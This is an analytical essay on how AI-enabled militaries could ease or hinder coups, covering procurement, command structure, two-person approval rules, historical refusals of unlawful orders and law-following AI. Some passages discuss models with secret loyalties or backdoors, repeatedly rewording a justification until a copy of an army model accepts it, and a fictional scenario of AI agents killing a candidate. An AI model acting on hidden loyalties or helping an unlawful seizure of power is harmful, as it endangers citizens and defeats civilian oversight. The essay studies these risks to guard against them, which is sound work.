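Michael now says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model. The leading company changes constantly, he argues, and a military tied to one supplier may be left with a worse model or have to accept that supplier's terms.

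Forethought's reason is that different companies' models can check one another. The Defense Department has moved toward buying from several companies, but the list of seven overstates the variety of models. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are on it largely for their cloud services and chips. Three or four developers supply most of the models that officers would consult. If all those models run on the same network, a hacker who controls the network may be able to tamper with every answer.

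Before the military adopts a new version of Claude, the Pentagon and cloud providers test it without Anthropic's supervision. The Brennan Center for Justice doubts that the Pentagon always has the data it needs to examine companies' proprietary systems, and reports that the department has sharply cut its testing of major weapons. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss a secret loyalty anyway, since auditors looking for one have often failed to find it.

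Competition also makes it easier for a government to ignore a supplier's refusal. In the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Had Anthropic been the only company able to do the work, he would have had to compromise, force it to comply or go without. People who hope that companies will restrain a government by refusing to sell therefore have reason to be less enthusiastic about having several suppliers.

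Having several suppliers lets armed forces check one model against another, which is probably a better safeguard against an independent military coup than one company's power to refuse to supply its models. Plotters would already have the models on their networks, so a refusal would come too late to stop them. But a second model that contradicted the first could still lead a wavering commander to call someone and check.

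## Who would command AI-enabled forces?

Having the right to command a force is different from being able to make it act. During the August 1991 coup attempt, Mikhail Gorbachev was still the Soviet Union's lawful commander-in-chief, but the plotters had cut the link to the briefcase he needed to order a nuclear strike. One of them, the defence minister, also had a briefcase. AI could widen this gap between authority and control, because more people can change what an automated force does without the right to give it orders.

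### From the president to the unit

By law, the American chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to a combatant commander, usually a four-star general or admiral, who runs operations in one region or one field, such as cyberspace. Suppose the president wants drones to strike a missile site in the Middle East. The secretary sends the order to Central Command, usually through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who advises the president and passes on orders but commands no forces. Central Command plans the attack and assigns it to a task force, the task force picks a drone unit, and the unit's commander tells the crews when to launch.

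The Army, Navy and other services are outside this chain of command. They recruit, train and equip forces and hand them to the combatant commanders. The Army's chief of staff therefore can't order a brigade to attack, and the general who can give that order didn't choose the brigade's weapons. Congress strengthened this division in 1986, mainly so that the services would fight better together, but the division also means that no single officer has all the powers that someone plotting a coup would want.

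Autonomy may remove people from the chain of command without formally changing it. Risa Brooks gives an example in War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*. The commander of an aircraft carrier's battle group might tell an AI system to protect the carrier, bypassing the subordinate commanders who coordinate the defence today. Those subordinates can currently question an order or ask who authorised it. Brooks also expects civilians to find it harder to challenge military advice that comes from a machine, and to suspect officers of hiding behind the technology.

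### People outside the chain of command

Several other groups can change what an AI-enabled force does, though none of them has the right to order an attack.

| Who | What they could change |
|---|---|
| People who configure the models | What a system refuses, what data it sees and whose instructions come first |
| People who approve software updates | The behaviour of a whole fleet at once |
| Holders of access keys | Who can log in, and which orders the machines accept as genuine |
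| Network operators | Which messages arrive, how late, and what each commander sees |
| Suppliers | What the next version does, and whether repairs and support continue |

A company that operates a network used by a military can block operations that depend on it. In 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend SpaceX's Starlink satellite service to Crimea so that drone boats could attack the Russian fleet there. Musk refused, and no Ukrainian commander could overrule him.

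A plotter would probably gain most from getting the access keys to military drones. A drone can check that an order carries the right cryptographic signature but not whether the officer who sent it is acting lawfully, so a captain with a stolen key may have as much control over it as the commander-in-chief. Keys also help the government, because it can cancel one in minutes, whereas removing a disloyal general requires convincing his subordinates that he no longer commands them. But the cancellation won't reach a drone that is out of contact.

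Many of these administrators are junior officers, civilians or contractors. An administrator could paralyse a force or turn it against its owner, but would still have nobody to occupy the ministries. Administrators are therefore more likely to help or stop a plot than to lead one. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to create an under secretary of defense for cyber, information and networks, which would put a senior civilian in charge of some of this work.

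### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator may launch a weapon that selects its own targets and fires without a person approving each shot, as long as people have used proper judgment in designing it and in deciding where and when to release it.

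What counts as "appropriate" has not been clearly defined, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive does, however, require two under secretaries and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

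The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026. But it is a department policy rather than a law, so a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The directive is mainly intended to stop machines from attacking people no human meant to attack. It gives much less protection against a human who deliberately misuses the machines. A general who sends drones to surround the parliament is exercising human judgement. His order is illegal, but the directive doesn't require anyone else to approve it.

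Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that requiring human approval for attacks may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI leaves them less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A crew that approves dozens of machine-generated targets an hour would struggle to notice that one of them is a government building.

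### The defence bill for 2027

Some campaigners want Congress to set a legal minimum for human involvement in decisions to kill. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for such a minimum, partly for the practical reason that unreliable weapons make an army less effective.

The Senate Armed Services Committee moved in this direction in June 2026, when it finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. Most of its rules on autonomous weapons came from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. As the Arms Control Association describes the draft, it would write the directive's review process into law and require that:

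- operators can supervise a system, stop it and take manual control
- the system keeps records of which targets it chose and why
- commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force
- the department collects data on failures and near misses
- AI never makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The committee also told the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it wants more autonomous weapons as well as more rules. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the technologies work against an adversary who adapts, although the department has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The bill from Senator Coons's office (2026) sorts weapons into two levels by how much danger they would pose to people if they malfunctioned. A loyal robot and a disloyal one could easily fall into the same level,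 because a robot that is disloyal by design is not malfunctioning.

The target records would help investigators after a coup attempt, and the ability to stop a system could help during one. But the system's operators would hold the controls, and they might be part of the plot. A separate provision would restrict the use of AI and autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). That would deny plotters a ready-made system to take over, though the Arms Control Association finds the provision's wording less specific than that of rival bills.

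The House Armed Services Committee instead wants the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, including AI that draws up target lists or operational plans (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). Planning is closer to what today's models could do for someone plotting to seize power, and a plotter would need a plan before using robots.

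Another Senate provision, Section 507 of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), deals with notifying Congress when certain generals and admirals lose their posts or leave early. It isn't about AI, but it would make it harder for a president to replace commanders quietly before a self-coup.

Congress does not appear to have passed a final version of the bill by early December 2026, so these rules are still proposals. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July and planned to attach a disputed voter identification bill. Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before because they opposed the war in Iran. On 23 July the Senate's leaders withdrew their motion to debate it, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

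The previous year's act is law, but it mostly requires the department to write policies. One provision sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to work out how to evaluate and govern advanced AI, according to the legal research group LawAI.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

While Congress argued over these rules, the Pentagon began to reorganise its drone forces. In spring 2026 it planned a smaller headquarters for them inside an existing command, and requested nearly $74 billion for drones and defences against them (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). In July Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the post of manager for unmanned systems, which reports directly to the department's leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026).

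On 30 September Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which is to be a full combatant command under a four-star officer. It would be the military's twelfth (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth said it would have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department hasn't published a full list of these powers, but services buy equipment, train people and manage careers, and most combatant commands can do little of this. Each service will also set up its own command to supply AutoWarCom with forces (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

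A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the new command. Its chief executive is Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs trader who is on leave as head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed drones for special operations. Both report directly to Hegseth.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the deadlines in a memo of 30 November 2026. Pentagon officials wanted to send instructions to the rest of the military and tell the services to create careers in robotics by 4 December. They intend to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of the year and propose a commander to President Donald Trump by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to start work by 1 October 2027.

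Hegseth's new autonomous command may have trouble meeting that date. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the Senate's provision for one is stuck in the defence bill. The start-up money is supposed to come from a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). In mid-November the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether the party had the votes for the administration's defence package (CBS News (2026), in *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). Under the November memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

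### Would one headquarters make a coup easier?

Who would command AI-enabled forces depends mainly on whether the people who buy and program the machines remain separate from the people who use them. Hegseth said at Quantico that the department would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". A commander who chose the drones, trained the crews, controlled the software and ran the operations would have more of what a coup requires than any American officer has today.

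The Senate's version of the command, in section 917 of its bill, is more limited. It would prepare robotic forces and write doctrine for them, but other commands would use them in operations. The Pentagon could choose not to create it, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, its commander could buy only test and prototype equipment, for up to $20 million per contract, but would be the main authority for testing robotic systems under realistic conditions. The commander would be a poor choice to judge whether the robots are safe, because the same officer would be responsible for getting them to the troops quickly.

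Standardisation is another risk. Responsible Statecraft reports that Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the committee, wants the command to standardise how all the services use unmanned systems. Common software would make the machines easier to use together, but also easier to hack all at once.

Scattered drone forces, however, are hard to supervise. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, has been setting up its own autonomous warfare command, according to Joint Base San Antonio, and each service has separate programmes. With one headquarters, Congress would know whom to question, and auditors could check one set of keys and logs. The Senate committee considered creating a new service or leaving the work to the existing ones, but preferred a command, partly because it would provide guardrails (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*).

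Special Operations Command is an encouraging precedent for AutoWarCom. It has bought its own equipment and trained its own troops since the late 1980s, and it has never threatened the government. In 2016 Congress gave a civilian assistant secretary more authority over the command's administration, and it could do the same for AutoWarCom.

One drone headquarters would probably be easier to supervise than a dozen separate programmes, as long as other commanders run the operations and someone outside the headquarters controls the updates and keys. If Hegseth creates it by delegation, no new law will guarantee either condition. For now, the arrangement also gives more power to the defense secretary than to any general, because the people building the command answer to him personally. It therefore increases the danger of a self-coup more than the danger of an independent military coup.

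### China's party army

China has designed its command system to stop generals from acting on their own. The People's Liberation Army belongs to the Communist Party rather than the state, and its soldiers swear to follow the Party's leadership. Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and the "chairman responsibility system" gives him the final say on every important matter. In larger units, a party committee makes the major decisions and the commander shares power with a political commissar of equal rank, so a commander planning a coup would have to win over or remove the commissar.

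Xi also keeps the army's networks under close control. In 2015 he combined its space, cyber and electronic warfare units in a Strategic Support Force. In 2024 he broke up that force and put its parts, including a new Information Support Force that runs the networks, directly under the commission. China abandoned its large technical command two years before the United States announced one. The reason may not have been coup-proofing, meaning measures that make a coup harder.

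Xi has also acted against the commission's generals. Six joined the commission with him in October 2022, and by the end of January 2026 five of them had been removed or put under investigation. They included Li Shangfu, who had briefly been defence minister; He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission; and Miao Hua, who had run the army's political work and so influenced promotions. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of the other two, Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused both of undermining the chairman responsibility system. The only general left on the commission with Xi was Zhang Shengmin, who was in charge of rooting out corruption.

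Outsiders can't tell whether any of these men was plotting. The purges may show that Xi can remove anyone he likes, that he doesn't trust the people he promoted, or both. Either way, they make it much harder for officers to organise, because nobody knows who will be purged next.

China's military commissars were meant to watch people, and automation would give them fewer soldiers and more programmers to watch. The Chinese system offers strong protection against the army acting independently but very little against its chairman, Xi Jinping. If the army's robots took orders from Xi alone, a general would find it even harder to rebel, and the commissars and committees would be less able to obstruct Xi.

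### Ukraine's unmanned forces

In June 2024 Ukraine became the first country to make unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. Robert Brovdi, a former grain trader, has led the branch since 2025. It answers to the commander-in-chief of the armed forces and through him to the president. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the American senators who proposed a robot command drew partly on Ukraine's example.

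Ordinary brigades also fly large numbers of drones, so the separate branch does not have a monopoly on them. A points scheme lets units that hit Russian targets choose new drones from an online marketplace. Hundreds of companies make drones, and volunteers raise money for more. Brovdi has said that his forces make up about 2% of the military but account for roughly a third of the targets it hits.

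Ukraine's dispersal of drones among its units would frustrate a drone commander who wanted to seize power, because thousands of other people have drones and don't need his permission to use them. Dispersal also makes the drones harder to control, since no headquarters could switch them all off and one angry unit could attack a minister with weapons it had bought itself. Ukraine has accepted this because dispersal helps it adapt quickly against Russia, but a country at peace would have less reason to.

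### Two keys

Forethought wants to prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. A limit on numbers won't do this, because a small force can succeed if no one else intervenes. The alternative is to require several people to approve the most dangerous orders, as the United States does with nuclear weapons.

Only the president can order an American nuclear strike, and he doesn't need anyone's consent. The two-person rule applies further down the chain of command. In the underground control centres for Minuteman missiles, two officers must each confirm that the order is genuine, then simultaneously turn launch switches that are too far apart for one person to reach. A second control centre must normally take part before the missiles will launch, and the crews need codes that come with the order. This arrangement guards against rogue officers, so it is a good model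 for preventing an independent military seizure of power. It is a poor model for preventing a self-coup because it doesn't constrain the president.

The details of the rule matter a great deal for drones. Suppose a general plotting a coup is one of five people who can approve the use of armed robots inside the country. Each of the other four has a 5% chance of agreeing to help him. In a real emergency, each of the five has a 95% chance of being reachable.

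| Who must approve | Chance the plotter gets approval | Chance of approval in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| The general alone | 100% | 95% |
| The general and one named colleague | 5% | 90% |
| Any two of the five | 19% | over 99.9% |
| Any three of the five | 1.4% | 99.9% |

If any two of the five officers can approve an order, the general needs only one of his four colleagues to agree. If each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing, his chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Requiring approval from any three of the five is better than requiring it from the general and one specific colleague, both for stopping him and for getting approval in an emergency. In practice his chances would be lower, because any colleague who refused could also report him.

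In this invented example, the general's 1.4% chance under the three-person rule depends on the five people deciding independently. If he chose all his colleagues and each is 50% likely to help him, his chance rises to 69%. The approvers should therefore come from different institutions, and no single officer should be able to appoint or dismiss them. A civilian minister, a regional commander and an official who holds the keys would be a better group than three generals from the same staff.

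### The cost in speed

The two-person rule barely slows nuclear forces, because the crews sit together waiting for a single order, which has never come. Drone crews may have to make many decisions in an hour. Suppose a missile travelling at 700 metres a second appears 25 kilometres from a ship. It will hit in about 36 seconds, and a second officer who takes 20 seconds to approve the defence uses more than half of that time. Jamming is an even bigger problem, because a drone that has lost contact can't receive approval. ARI lists the ability to operate without communications among autonomy's main benefits.

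An army could avoid most of this delay by requiring approval for each mission rather than each shot. Several people would agree beforehand on where a group of drones may operate, for how long and against what targets, and the drones could then react at full speed within those limits. Ships could defend themselves without prior approval. Moving hundreds of armed robots into the capital takes hours anyway, so spending ten minutes finding two more approvers would rarely matter.

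A surprise attack on the capital would be the exception, because loyal forces might need to act at home within minutes, perhaps with some of the approvers dead. Commanders would reasonably ask for an emergency override, which a plotter would try to trigger by claiming an emergency. One way to limit this risk is to let the override cover air defence but not ground robots or attacks on government buildings.

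Anyone who can change the software can remove all these limits, so updates and new keys would also need approval from several people. American nuclear practice applies the two-person rule to maintenance for much the same reason. An urgent fix for a hacked drone might have to go out within hours, but most updates can wait a day.

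## Would senior officers refuse an unlawful order, and would AI?

A rule that several people must approve an order works only if some of them are willing to refuse. A civilian leader who wants to keep power unlawfully usually needs soldiers to close a parliament, arrest rivals or stop a vote count. An army can prevent this mainly by refusing, but it usually doesn't. Zhu, and separately Chin and Wright, count about four in five self-coups as successful.

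### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The army's chief of staff, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Under the constitution the president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly asks, so Yoon needed to keep the lawmakers from voting. He sent hundreds of soldiers to the Assembly, the election commission and other sites.

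Some officers obeyed and others stalled. A colonel at the Capital Defense Command, which controls the airspace over central Seoul, held up the special forces' helicopters for about forty minutes because he couldn't find out what the flight was for. Counterintelligence officers sent to seize the election commission's servers waited nearby instead after their command's lawyers objected.

The special forces who did arrive smashed windows at the Assembly and scuffled with protesters, according to the Milwaukee Independent. In *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (Park, 2026), a guard describes holding on to two soldiers as they pushed past the staff. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, later testified that Yoon telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. His soldiers didn't do it. Colonel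 Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander gave him a similar order. Cho replied that his unit couldn't do this alone, and told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the Assembly.

Lawmakers and citizens had meanwhile barricaded the entrances. Within two and a half hours of Yoon's declaration, the Assembly voted to end martial law, according to Just Security. The troops left soon afterwards, and Yoon accepted the vote before dawn.

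When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed lawmakers' quick vote to lift martial law to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. "Passive compliance" describes the officers' conduct better than "refusal", since no senior commander publicly defied the president. Officers delayed, asked questions and did not fully carry out their orders, which gave lawmakers the couple of hours they needed.

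In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five of the commanders to between nine and eighteen years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Kwak got the shortest term. Yoon is appealing against a life sentence for insurrection, and the ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026)). A special counsel named even Colonel Cho as a suspect in July 2026, and Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, '공'과 '과' 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) reports that opinion is split over whether the investigation is principled or overreach.

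One of Yoon's orders met much less resistance. In October 2024 the military secretly flew drones to Pyongyang. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court gave Yoon 23 years for ordering the flights, which prosecutors said he meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). Soldiers can refuse to take part in a power grab only if they recognize it as one, and to the people operating the drones, a covert flight over an enemy capital would have looked like ordinary military work.

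### Brazil, 2022 to 2023

President Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on 30 October 2022. Over the next six weeks, according to police investigators and court testimony, Bolsonaro and his defence minister showed the service chiefs drafts of a decree that would have imposed emergency rule and reopened the result.

The army commander, General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force commander, Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Júnior, refused. Baptista testified that the navy's commander, Admiral Almir Garnier, put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal, which Garnier denied. Baptista also testified that Freire Gomes told Bolsonaro he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes remembered giving a milder warning about the legal consequences.

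Bolsonaro's running mate, a retired general, then urged allies to attack the two reluctant chiefs on social media. Some army special forces officers planned to kill Lula, his vice-president-elect and a Supreme Court judge. They called off an operation against the judge on 15 December. The police concluded that the wider plot stalled because the army's commander wouldn't join.

Lula took office on 1 January 2023. A week later Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, hoping that the army would step in. It didn't, but that night soldiers kept the police from arresting rioters who had returned to their camp outside army headquarters. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to more than 27 years in prison and Garnier to 24.

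It mattered which chiefs refused, because Brazil's army is far larger than its navy and Garnier's support meant little without Freire Gomes's. The chiefs who refused may not have acted only on principle. American officials had repeatedly told Brazil's military to respect the election, and a general who expected a coup to end in isolation and prison had good reason to stay out. Freire Gomes had also let the camp outside his headquarters stand for weeks.

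### Tunisia, 2011 and 2021

The best-known refusal to fire on protesters during the Arab uprisings may never have happened. Protests against Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, began in December 2010, and the police killed many demonstrators. In January 2011 a story spread that the army's chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, had refused an order to fire on the crowds. Ben Ali fled to Saudi Arabia on 14 January, and Ammar became a national hero.

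The blogger Yassine Ayari later said he had made up the story. Nobody has produced a written order to shoot, and other events explain much of Ben Ali's flight. The police were losing control of the streets. On the last afternoon, a police colonel acting on his own initiative detained members of the president's family at the airport, and the head of the presidential guard urged Ben Ali to leave.

Still, the army did not rescue Ben Ali. Soldiers guarded public buildings and in some towns stood between the police and the protesters. Ben Ali had kept the army small and poor and relied on the police, so its officers had little to lose when he fell. An army can withhold its support without refusing an order. Whatever Ammar did or didn't say, the army left politics to civilians, and Tunisians elected an assembly that October.

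Ten years later the same army complied. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, citing the emergency powers in Article 80 of the constitution. Soldiers closed the parliament building and turned its speaker away at the gate. When the deputy speaker reminded them that they had sworn to protect the constitution, one soldier replied that they had sworn to protect the homeland.

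Article 80 required parliament to remain in session throughout an emergency, so Saied's order was very probably unlawful. But the Constitutional Court that should have decided the question had never been set up, because politicians couldn't agree on its members. Parliament was also deeply unpopular, and crowds celebrated its closure. The soldiers had an order from their commander-in-chief, a legal argument for it and no judge to contradict him. Saied has ruled more or less alone ever since.

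### When armies desert their rulers

Political scientists have mostly studied refusal during mass uprisings against dictators. Eva Bellin, who compared the Arab states, emphasises how far officers depend on the ruler personally. Officers whose careers follow rules, as in Tunisia, can expect the army to survive the president's fall. But if the ruler's relatives and members of his sect hold the key commands, as in Syria under Bashar al-Assad, officers expect to fall with him, so they fire on protesters. Zoltan Barany gives particular weight to an army's internal cohesion, since divisions between elite and ordinary units, or between officers and conscripts, make commanders doubt that their men will obey.

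Soldiers also find it harder to fire on large, peaceful crowds that include people like themselves, and rulers know this. Bahrain's monarchy recruits many of its security forces from abroad, and those forces stayed loyal during the 2011 protests.

These findings come from a small number of revolutions, in which several causes usually pushed toward the same outcome. They also concern a different decision from the one the Korean and Brazilian commanders faced, who had to judge a president's order before any massacre or collapse. Officers' expectations about who will win probably affect both decisions. The Soviet commandos of August 1991 balked partly because they thought politicians would blame them afterwards.

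### The legal duty, and why doubtful orders go through

Most democracies tell soldiers to refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful. In 1958 an Israeli military court ruled on the case of border police who had shot villagers for breaking a curfew the villagers didn't know about. The court compared a manifestly unlawful order to one with a black flag flying above it. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president. Under American military law, obeying orders is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

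The law favours obedience to every other order. The American *Manual for Courts-Martial* lets soldiers infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys does so at his own risk. This inference fails only for a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. South Korean law still simply requires soldiers to obey a superior's official orders. Kim Hyo-jung (2026) reports in *軍명령 거부절차 마련 검토* that the defence ministry has been working on an amendment under which soldiers would object first and could refuse in certain cases.

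A seizure of power usually begins with orders to guard a building, move a battalion or take over a broadcaster, each of which could be lawful in a real emergency. Plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to carry out a massacre, rarely come first.

A rough calculation shows how the incentives work. Suppose refusing a lawful order costs an officer 5, in ruined career and possible prison, and a conviction for obeying an unlawful one costs 15. Let q be his estimate of the chance that the order is unlawful, and s the chance that anyone will prosecute him if it is. Refusing is the safer choice when:

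q × s × 15 > (1 − q) × 5

If an officer sees a 50% chance of being prosecuted for obeying an unlawful order, he should refuse once he thinks the order is more than 40% likely to be unlawful. If he thinks that the leader will probably win, or will pardon everyone who helped, he might put the chance of prosecution at only 10%, and he should then obey unless he is at least 77% sure that the order is unlawful. These numbers are invented and leave out conscience, which clearly influences some officers. But they show how a leader can weaken this check without changing the law, by increasing the penalty for refusing or making prosecution for obeying less likely.

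President Donald Trump's removal of senior officers in 2025 was within his powers, and their successors may be just as firm. But an officer who has watched colleagues lose their posts will see refusing an order as riskier. The dismissals of military lawyers could matter more. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. A commander who doubts that an order is lawful normally asks a lawyer. If the lawyer approves it, the commander has a defence, and if the lawyer objects, he has a reason to wait, as the Korean counterintelligence officers did.

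### The American dispute

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans or former intelligence officers, published a video telling service members that they could and must refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon began investigating one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and moved to reduce his retirement rank.

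In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers. Two days later a federal judge, Richard Leon, blocked Hegseth's attempt to punish Kelly, ruling that it probably violated his right to free speech.

The video was correct about the law, but its critics complained that it named no particular order. A corporal who is told that some orders are illegal, but not which ones, may refuse a lawful one or learn nothing useful. The administration also maintained that all the president's orders were lawful.

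In September 2025, American forces began killing people on boats that the government said were carrying drugs. In the first attack, they struck the boat a second time and killed two survivors clinging to the wreck. The Pentagon's law of war manual lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal one. The admiral in charge told Congress that the wreck and its cargo were still a legitimate target. The Justice Department had already written an opinion that the campaign was lawful and that those taking part would not face prosecution.

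These strikes show how advance approval from the president's lawyers affects the duty to refuse, though nobody was using them to seize power. The legal opinion lowers both q and s in the calculation above, and an officer who still refuses is setting his own reading of the law against the government's.

### What automation would remove

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken people's control over their institutions step by step, without a sudden takeover. In the paper's account, a government can't mistreat its army and police, or the people they come from, too badly, because these forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders, as whole organisations or as individuals. Both limits weaken if machines replace soldiers and police. The paper adds that officials who want control will find this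 attractive, because a reliably controlled AI system doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

Forethought makes the same point about coups in particular. Military AI today follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Once the operators are gone, the machines will have no grounds for refusing an order unless somebody builds them in. Forethought expects officials to be reluctant to let machines overrule commanders on difficult legal questions.

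Bahrain's foreign recruits have few ties to the people they police, and a robot would have none, so the recruits are a mild version of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. If soldiers could no longer use their discretion, this would help generals acting for themselves as much as presidents. Colonel Cho could slow his commander down because the commander needed Cho's soldiers.

Automating forces could remove a useful safeguard even though human refusal is unreliable, because soldiers vary in whether they obey. Suppose ten units each have a 30% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of one another. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If the ten units run copies of one AI model that has the same 30% chance of refusing, they all refuse or obey together, and the chance that all ten obey is 70%.

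A leader could also rehearse an unlawful order on a copy of the AI that would receive it. Bolsonaro took a risk each time he sounded out his service chiefs, because any of them could report him. Forethought warns that leaders might use AI to craft justifications that persuade the army's systems to support a coup. Someone with a private copy of the army's model could try one wording after another. If each had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

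### AI that follows the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose building the duty to refuse into AI systems. A law-following AI works loyally for its user but won't carry out illegal orders or use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which obey their principal and treat the law only as a risk to manage on the principal's behalf.

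*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) includes a fictional scenario set in 2032, in which an American president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. They hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge, and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse such an order and could go to prison for obeying it, but AI agents can't be imprisoned. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want Congress to fund AI agents only if they are proven, before deployment, to refuse to break a core set of constitutional and criminal laws.

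Knowledge of the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI refusing unlawful orders. OpenAI's o3 model was already earning top marks in law school exams in 2025, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Getting an AI to obey the law reliably is harder. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that nobody can reduce the behaviour of systems trained by deep learning to fixed rules, so a developer can't simply write legality into the code. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves say there could be a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches the constraint off. The drones over Pyongyang also suggest that a machine with information only about its own small task may have no way to detect that the task is part of a crime.

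The hardest case is a constitutional crisis. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders the army's robots to close parliament, parliament votes to remove the president, and no court has ruled. *Law-Following AI* considers several ways for an AI system to decide what the law requires, but each is difficult to apply here.

A law-following AI could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then reach a very unorthodox conclusion and act on it with force. It could instead predict what a court would decide. This ties it to a human authority, but many rules that bind a government never come before a judge. The system would also need to ignore some accurate predictions, such as that the president will pardon everyone involved. A third option is to accept the government's own legal opinion. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive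 branch, so this would remove the constraint when the president is the one breaking the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think Congress could probably require law-following AI despite that power, but they want the argument to be airtight first.

South Korea would have been an easier test for an AI system than Tunisia in 2021. South Korea's constitution plainly requires the president to lift martial law when the Assembly votes to end it, so a system that knew the text and the result of the vote should have stopped helping Yoon. Tunisia's constitution was fairly clear too, but the country had no constitutional court whose ruling a system could predict.

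Machines that did nothing until the authorities agreed would not stop someone with a few obedient units from seizing power. A better rule might be for the machines to keep protecting parliament, the courts and the election authorities as they did before the dispute, and to refuse any new order to use force against these institutions. Someone would still have to define the protected institutions in advance and prevent the president and the generals from controlling the definition.

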